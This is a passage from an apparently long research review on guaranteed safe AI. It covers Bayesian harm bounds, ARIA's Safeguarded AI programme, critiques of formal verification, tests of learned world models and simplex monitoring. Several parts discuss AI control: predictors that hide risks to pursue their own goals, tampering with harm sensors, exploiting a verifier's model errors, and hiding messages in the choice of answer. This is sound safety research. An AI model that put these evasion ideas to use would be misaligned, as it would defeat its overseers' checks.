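With ε = 0.001, this is 90 percent for 100 steps and 37 percent for 1,000. The formula is correct if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given no earlier error. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the union bound gives 1 − nε, which is zero for 1,000 steps. Using either bound also requires knowing ε, and an estimate from days with ordinary current would be far too low for the corroded line.

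The group therefore also recommends monitoring the AI while it runs, with a trustworthy backup that can take over if observations contradict the model. Operators could approve the AI for only a limited period, after which it would need to be verified again.

### Bounding harm under a posterior over theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) takes the worst case over only the theories of the world that remain plausible. Taking it over every conceivable theory would forbid almost everything. If one of the plausible theories is correct, the highest risk that any of them predicts is at least as high as the correct theory's prediction, so nobody needs to know which one is correct. The method can also give less weight to theories that fit the data badly.

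Their main bound applies even when observations depend on earlier ones, as they do when an AI's actions affect what it observes. It uses the *posterior*, which is the probability of each theory given the data:

1. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
2. Divide each theory's probability by the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. Keep the theory if the result is at least α.
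3. Take the highest probability of harm among the remaining theories.

The theorem requires α to be less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at all times and for every action.

In the grid example, each theory started with a probability of one third. If δ is 10 percent, α must be below 0.033, so suppose it is 0.03. The ratios for A, B and C are 1, 0.26 and 0.05, so all three remain and the bound is 8 percent. After the extra 1,000 days, B's ratio is 0.016, only A remains, and the bound falls to 0.1 percent. If one of the three theories is right, the chance that such a bound ever fails is at most 10 percent. The theorem guarantees nothing for the corroded line, because the true theory started with a probability of zero.

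Bengio and colleagues state this assumption and list finding a way around it as an open problem. They note that, for independent observations, if the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to it in how well they predict the observations. Such a theory can still be badly wrong about harm.

The group tested the bound in a simulated game with ten possible actions. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones determined the average rewards, so there were 1,024 theories, and the true one was always among them. A reward above a certain level counted as harm and ended the game. When α was close to zero, the AI was seldom harmed, but the safety check rejected almost every action. When α was close to 1, the AI was often harmed. Values in between performed about as well as a check based on the average.

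Each theory began with a probability of 1/1,024, so a guarantee that holds with 95 percent probability requires α below about 0.00005. A check strict enough for the theorem to guarantee safety in this game would therefore probably block nearly everything useful the AI could do.

The bound also depends on how people record harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when a sensor records it. As long as the sensor works, no data can distinguish the two theories. A cautious check would keep both, so it could reject an action that disables the sensor if tampering is harmful under the first theory. Bengio and colleagues also ask how to stop an AI from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

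### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Computing an exact posterior is usually impossible, so a neural network would have to approximate it. That network might learn goals of its own and hide risks to achieve them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a suitable training method makes this unlikely.

Their method labels most text as a claim someone made. If a report states that a power line is safe, the training data record that its author wrote this, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the line is safe. This should teach the predictor to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. A separate check withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too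 much.

The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use would exceed a chosen level of risk even with this check:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The definition of R groups all possible predictors by training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

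Bengio and colleagues state four main ingredients of their safety argument:

- Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss. The group argues that serious harm would usually require many coordinated underestimates of risk.
- Training does not greatly increase their share by accident.
- No part of training rewards or selects predictors for the consequences of their answers.
- Nobody has designed the data or the starting probabilities to steer the predictor towards harm.

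The group gives reasons to think that C and R are small, and the theorem's usefulness depends on how good those reasons are. The paper also lists requirements for the program that labels the text but does not give a complete algorithm for it, so the design is unfinished.

The theorem defines danger by the posterior, not by what would actually happen. Whether the data are sufficient to recognise the relevant hazards is, in the group's words, "a separate, credible question". The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by missing data. If the posterior came from the three grid models, a perfectly honest predictor would put the risk for the corroded line at 0.11 percent.

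### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, has tried to turn these ideas into working systems through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's web page gives the budget as £59 million. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, published the original plan in February 2024. In an early description, ARIA promised the kind of safety guarantees people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

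Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would work like this:

1. AI systems help experts write a world model and a specification, and people review every change.
2. An AI searches for a proof that another AI system meets the specification.
3. A small, formally verified program checks the proof.
4. If the proof is correct, people may put the system into use.

One example of a specification allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. People had to audit the world model because every later step relies on it, so the plan roughly corresponds to level 3.

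The programme had three strands: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. Dalrymple preferred applications that scientists already understood and could measure, and whose outcomes were not too sensitive to initial conditions. The plan also included monitoring for signs that the real environment differed from the model. ARIA later revised the plan to give the machine-learning money to a single large team, and added the goal of building AI that estimates probabilities relative to a world model.

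That team never started work because ARIA stopped Phase 2 of the machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated 28 November. General AI models had improved faster than he expected over the previous year, and he now thought they would soon acquire many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. He had already thought ARIA would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. The agency moved the £18 million for this work to the tools.

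ARIA later cancelled the planned second phase of applications to physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. The original aim had been to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA said rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. It also considered the need for reliable tools most urgent in cybersecurity. Existing projects continued, including one on drug supply chains whose team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. Nora Ammann became director and Dalrymple a technical adviser.

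The second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* of May 2026, adds another reason for the changes, which is that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. It now aims to build open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and verify software. An earlier American programme had shown that verified software can be secure. Its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a helicopter. A funding call open until 1 July 2026 sought teams to build verified components and teams to attack them.

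None of these documents cites the difficulty of building accurate world models as a reason for the changes. But the new focus makes the programme less dependent on models of the physical world for now, since a proof about a firewall requires a model of computers and attackers but not of patients or power lines.

Ammann still plans to extend the work to physical systems as the tools improve, and keeps both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty in the design. The programme is due to end in late 2027. For fields such as climate science and epidemiology, where causes are uncertain, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. In 1985, Brian Cantwell Smith proposed a similar change of wording for all program proofs.

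## How far the lessons from control apply to guaranteed safe AI

A guarantee relative to a world model is only as good as the evidence for that model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued that guaranteed safe AI therefore leaves the main problem unsolved. He said of the problem that "you've just moved it around a bit", since a developer who had to show that an AI is safe now has to show that a world model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, supports formal verification as one method among several. He would rather people did *threat modelling* directly, by listing the harms they fear and asking whether each could happen.

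Nora Ammann, now director of the Safeguarded AI programme, answered him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that writing them down as a formal model lets other people check and improve them. The example of the corroded power line supports her, because an engineer who reads three written models of the line can see that none includes a joint, and can go and measure one. Her reply therefore works for world models that people can audit, at level 3 or above in the ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues, but not for the trained simulators at level 1, which nobody can read this way. Writing an auditable model also involves threat modelling, since someone has to think of the joint before adding it.

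In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but AI in general to argue that they are necessary. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the framework was less than a year old. ARIA has since cancelled the planned second phase of its physical applications, which makes an early demonstration on a physical system less likely.

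The complaint about scope is largely right. Ammann herself recommends the approach for electricity grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists already understand, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular people do.

### How much biology a guarantee needs

Andrew Dickson, another critic whom Ammann answers, doubts that anyone can model the physical world well enough to support strong guarantees. He points to the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers formally verified that the onboard software was free of certain bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing or a defective transistor.

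Both critics object to a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds said it would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson argued that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating the whole human body. Omohundro replied, in another comment on Ammann's post, that the proposal was much narrower. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper would stop an AI from making anything else. Ammann describes a more ambitious check for whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell.

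| Property to prove | What the world model must describe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The machine makes only sequences on an approved list | The machine and the ways someone could tamper with it | The list may contain mistakes, and useful new sequences have to wait for approval |
| No protein of the virus can help it enter a human cell | How each viral protein interacts with each protein on the cell's surface | It misses other harms, such as toxins, and would block some gene therapies |
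| The sequence cannot harm anyone | Human biology, and what people might do with the sequence | Nobody can build the model |

The critics are right about the last row. In the first row, the board has already made the biological judgement, and the proof protects that judgement from an AI that tries to get around it. That is useful, even though the proof doesn't show whether the board was right. Ammann concedes that her own system, which would also produce antibodies against each threat, is too hard to build today.

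Her check relies on a conservative bound. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature, and a safety proof may need only that. Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that such bounds can be both correct and tight enough to use. In control, Harapanahalli and colleagues' bounds for a quadrotor were tight enough to use, but Geng and colleagues could prove very little with the bound they added for the pole on a cart. A developer has to find out for each application whether the bound is tight enough.

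A guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of failure, as Ammann points out. A limit of 1 percent may be enough for a cooling system that someone can repair, but not against an attacker who can keep trying. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### Good directions from a bad map

The glucose networks predicted well on held-out data, but two of the three got insulin's effect wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan, using shortest routes for some, shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths for others, and random walks for the rest.

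Almost every turn the transformers predicted was legal. But if two routes lead to the same junction and the destination is the same, the same onward routes should be possible. The group tested whether this held for the transformers' predictions, using a score called *compression precision*, which is 1 for a perfect model of the map. They also sometimes forced detours by replacing the transformer's chosen turn with another legal turn at random.

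| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression precision | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, detours at 1% of turns | Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | About 100% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest on altered maps | About 100% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | About 100% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The map implied by the random-walk transformer's directions contained impossible streets that crossed over others. A map drawn from correct directions, with random errors added at the transformer's error rate, was much better, so occasional errors do not explain the impossible streets.

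Checking one step at a time can miss such problems completely. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, still makes legal moves in more than 99 percent of positions because the columns are rarely full.

The random-walk transformer handled detours best, probably because its training data included turns that efficient routes leave out. Its map was still wrong, and it produced valid routes only 74 percent of the time when detours replaced 75 percent of turns. Varied actions in the training data seem to help a lot, but they don't guarantee that the network learns the true structure.

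A later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. The model predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and several did not include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

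*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the transformer's design. The transformer had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins and had to learn from data which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. Their transformer learned to fit an ellipse, as Kepler had, when given a long record of past positions, and to represent forces, as Newton had, when given only the most recent ones.

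This is encouraging for learned world models, but the researchers chose the restriction because they knew that a planet's next position depends only on its recent motion. Both versions can continue an orbit. If a spacecraft fires its engine, the ellipse no longer applies, but an engineer can still start from a model of forces.

For a general AI agent, the gap between past data and new actions is likely to be wider than in control. An agent that can write programs, send messages and spend money has far more possible actions than a taxi, and records of past behaviour will contain few of them. People also change their behaviour in response to the agent. If an AI sets prices in a supply chain, buyers who work out its rule may stockpile before each increase, which they had no reason to do when the earlier data was collected. A narrow task avoids much of this difficulty. If an AI controls only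 the current in a power line, engineers can try randomly chosen currents on a test line and measure what happens.

### Testing where the planner will go

The *Doom* controller found flaws in its imagined game because training rewarded it for doing so. A model's errors can also harm a planner's choices without such training, when the planner reaches situations that the model's tests did not cover. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studied this with *code world models*, which are world models that a language model writes as programs. A planner runs the program to look ahead before choosing a move. Developers typically accept the program once it reproduces every move in a sample of random games.

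One game had a tiebreak rule that decided 2.5 percent of random games but about half of the games between competent planners. A program that left out this rule could pass the check with 100 percent accuracy, and it was right about at least 98 percent of the states that the planner visited. But a planner without the rule scored only 40.4 percent over 4,800 games against an opponent that used the true rules, compared with about 50 percent when both planners used the true rules.

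Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the expected loss:

danger = cost of the missing rule × (1 − r)ᴺ

Here r is the share of random games in which the rule matters, and N is the number of games in the check. The last factor is the chance that none of those games reveals the omission. With 100 games, that chance is about 8 percent if r is 2.5 percent, but about 99 percent if r is 0.01 percent.

In a game with hidden information, which Aguilar Martín designed to show the effect, a faulty program passed all 8,156 checks, but the planner using it lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with one played by a trusted planner produced four mismatches, and the program failed the check. Testing a world model in the situations that matter can therefore take very little effort, provided that the tester has the true rules and a planner that can reach those situations.

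A safety proof based on a world model may be less reliable for a very capable AI, because the AI can consider enough plans to find the model's errors. Suppose a world model of a power grid wrongly predicts that one in every 100,000 dangerous plans is safe. An AI that considers 1,000 dangerous plans will probably not come across such an error, while one that considers ten million will find about 100. If the model also predicts that some of those plans will deliver the most electricity, the AI will choose one of them over the safe plans, even if it has no intention to deceive.

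Ammann suggests restricting the AI's choice by having the verifier require a proof that the AI's solution is correct and that no other solution exists. The AI could then only give that answer or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,000 solutions were acceptable, its choice could convey about ten bits, and 100 such answers could hide a message of about 125 characters. The restriction makes manipulation much harder, but the single answer is correct only relative to the world model, so it can still depend on an error in that model. Many practical tasks have more than one good solution. For these, Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the choice can convey.

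### Confidence and a backup controller

In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, the networks all agreed on the wrong speed, and world models built by AI could have the same weakness. A language model that writes ten hypotheses about a power line and another that reviews them may both have been trained on the same textbooks. If those textbooks omit corroded joints, the hypotheses and a favourable review add no evidence about the joints.

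In Ammann's plan for writing world models, AI assistants propose changes and look for surprising consequences, and human experts audit the result. She does not want to automate the writing completely, because the AI could make mistakes or pursue aims of its own. The audit helps only as long as the experts can keep up with what the AI writes.

Measurements from the system itself provide a more independent check. Ammann describes a *black-box simplex* design, in which a simple backup controller can take over from the AI. The verifier checks only whether the backup could still keep the system safe after the AI's next few steps, which is much easier than checking a long plan.

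Suppose a power line must not exceed 90°C. According to the world model, the line heats by at most 3 degrees a minute, and the backup needs two minutes to reduce the current. The program checks the temperature every minute. It lets the AI continue only if the line is at 81°C or less, because one more minute under the AI and two under the backup could add 9 degrees.

Now suppose a corroded joint heats the line by 10 degrees a minute. If this starts at 81 degrees, the next reading will be 91 and the backup will be too late. If it starts at 60, the next reading will be 70. That rise is more than the world model allows, so a monitor can switch to the backup at once. The line reaches 90 degrees two minutes later, just within the limit.

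The proof assumes that the line heats by at most 3 degrees a minute, and the monitor checks whether it does. Hatfield-Dodds calls this kind of monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if anyone believed there was a guarantee. This objection overlooks that the guarantee depends on the assumption being monitored.

Monitoring works best for harms that build up slowly and that someone can stop. If an AI publishes instructions for making a pathogen, the first clear sign of trouble may come after the harm is irreversible. For one-off harms like this, a developer has to rely much more on the check made before the AI acts.

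### Assumptions about people and about software

The limit of 3 degrees a minute plays the same role as the Lipschitz constant in the control proofs, and data alone cannot supply it. Vafa and colleagues appeal to the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which states, roughly, that no learning method beats any other on average if every possible rule could have produced the data. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) cites a related result about recovering hidden causes from observations. If the causes produce the observations nonlinearly, recovery is generally impossible without further assumptions.

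Physics often justifies such assumptions for machines, but no comparable law limits how much people's behaviour can change. When people act independently, their average behaviour can still be predictable. Suppose 100,000 households each have an independent 10 percent chance of running a 2-kilowatt heater. Total demand will be about 20 megawatts and will typically vary by only 0.2 megawatts. But if an AI announces an hour of free electricity and every household turns its heater on, demand could reach 200 megawatts. The AI's own action would then have made a model that assumes independence wrong by a factor of ten.

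Software is the most favourable case, because a programming language can have an exact definition. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a neural network that had learned to add binary numbers. An automated method extracted its algorithm as Python code, and researchers then used Dafny, a verification language, to prove that the algorithm adds any two numbers correctly. The proof required no measurements of a physical system, because mathematics defines addition. Tegmark called it a toy example, and addition is far simpler than most of what people want from AI.

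Even with software, the assumptions a proof needs depend on the claim. Omohundro argues that a proof about the software is enough if attackers can reach a computer only through its network connection. If they can open the case, the proof also needs a model of the hardware and of what they can do to it. Proving that a program resists attack is much easier than proving that it will never damage any other program on the internet, which would require a model of all those programs.

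Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but does not think it can replace other work on AI safety, because developers will still use machine learning for tasks that explicit programs do badly. He also doubts that people can stay safe by building AI only as a tool, because a user can write a loop that repeatedly asks the tool for the best next action and carries it out. In response, Omohundro proposes putting a gatekeeper between the AI and anything it could damage. That could work if the gatekeeper controls every route to the outside world, which is easier to arrange for a DNA machine than for a general assistant.

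### World models written as code

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that when a world model is written as code, people can inspect it, rerun it and verify it independently of the language model that wrote it.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) reports another advantage of world models written as code, which is their accuracy. A language model turned the written rules of three small simulated worlds, such as a queue of patients waiting for treatment, into programs. The programs predicted all 24 test runs of 20 steps exactly. When the same language model predicted each step directly from the rules, it got none of the 24 runs completely right.

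Step-by-step prediction risks a new error at every step. A correct program gives the right answer every time, but an incorrect one repeats its mistake whenever the same situation occurs.

The verification in this study was also weaker than the word suggests. The group accepted a program if it ran without errors and never broke certain declared conditions, with optional review by a second language model. This check accepted every program that a small language model wrote, although none handled every case correctly. Schwoebel and colleagues say that passing the check does not show that the rules match the real domain, and they call a world with subtly wrong rules "a confidently-wrong teacher".

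Consider a program with this line:

new glucose = glucose + 50 × dose

A verifier could prove that the program follows the rule "each unit of insulin raises glucose by 50" for every possible input. A doctor reading the rule would see immediately that it is wrong, because insulin lowers glucose. If the rule instead said that each unit lowers glucose by 50, but a particular patient's glucose falls by only 25, the doctor would need measurements to find the error. If the program had no variable for meals, the doctor would have to notice the omission. Readable code therefore makes some errors much easier to find, but neither reading it nor verifying it can replace data about the patient.

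Giving the language model more examples may not fill the gap either. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, language models wrote correct code for the rules they were given but did not work out the missing tiebreak rule, even from examples chosen to show it. This suggests that someone has to think of the important rules and write them down. The experiments covered two sizes of one family of models, so newer models may do better.

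### Measured error and assurance

Where nobody can write the rules down, we can instead learn the world model and measure how far to trust it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes agents that do this continuously. The agent learns a simplified model of its environment and estimates the *abstraction error*, the gap between how the model and the environment behave. A verifier uses both to issue a certificate, and updates the certificate as new data arrive.

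In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot has learned to navigate a warehouse's main corridor. It then discovers a shortcut that its world model predicts is safe, but forklifts that the robot has never encountered also use the shortcut. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has enough data about it.

The verifier needs a separate error estimate for each part of the warehouse, since an average could hide mistakes on a route that the robot seldom takes. Delgrange acknowledges that current methods fall short because they tend to give very cautious estimates and often assume that the data distribution stays the same or that the agent has already explored everywhere. The paper is a research agenda with no experiments of its own, though it cites earlier work that measured abstraction error in learned models. Even a good local estimate would need updating if forklifts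 started to use the main corridor.

In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, a University of York article, Zou (2026) compares what a predictive model learns with what a safety engineer has to justify. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but the engineer also needs to know how worsening visibility affects a particular vehicle and at what point it should stop. Zou therefore wants world models to have explicit assumptions, operating limits and causal relationships, and plans to introduce a design called structural causal world models.

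This would address a weakness of the glucose networks, because a physiologist would see that a causal diagram with no arrow from meals to glucose was wrong. But an arrow does not establish how strong the effect is, and Cornish and colleagues showed that records of past behaviour may not be enough to determine it. The article gives no test results. A fair test would be to deliberately reduce visibility on a closed track and compare how well a causal model and an ordinary predictive model forecast the vehicle's failures.
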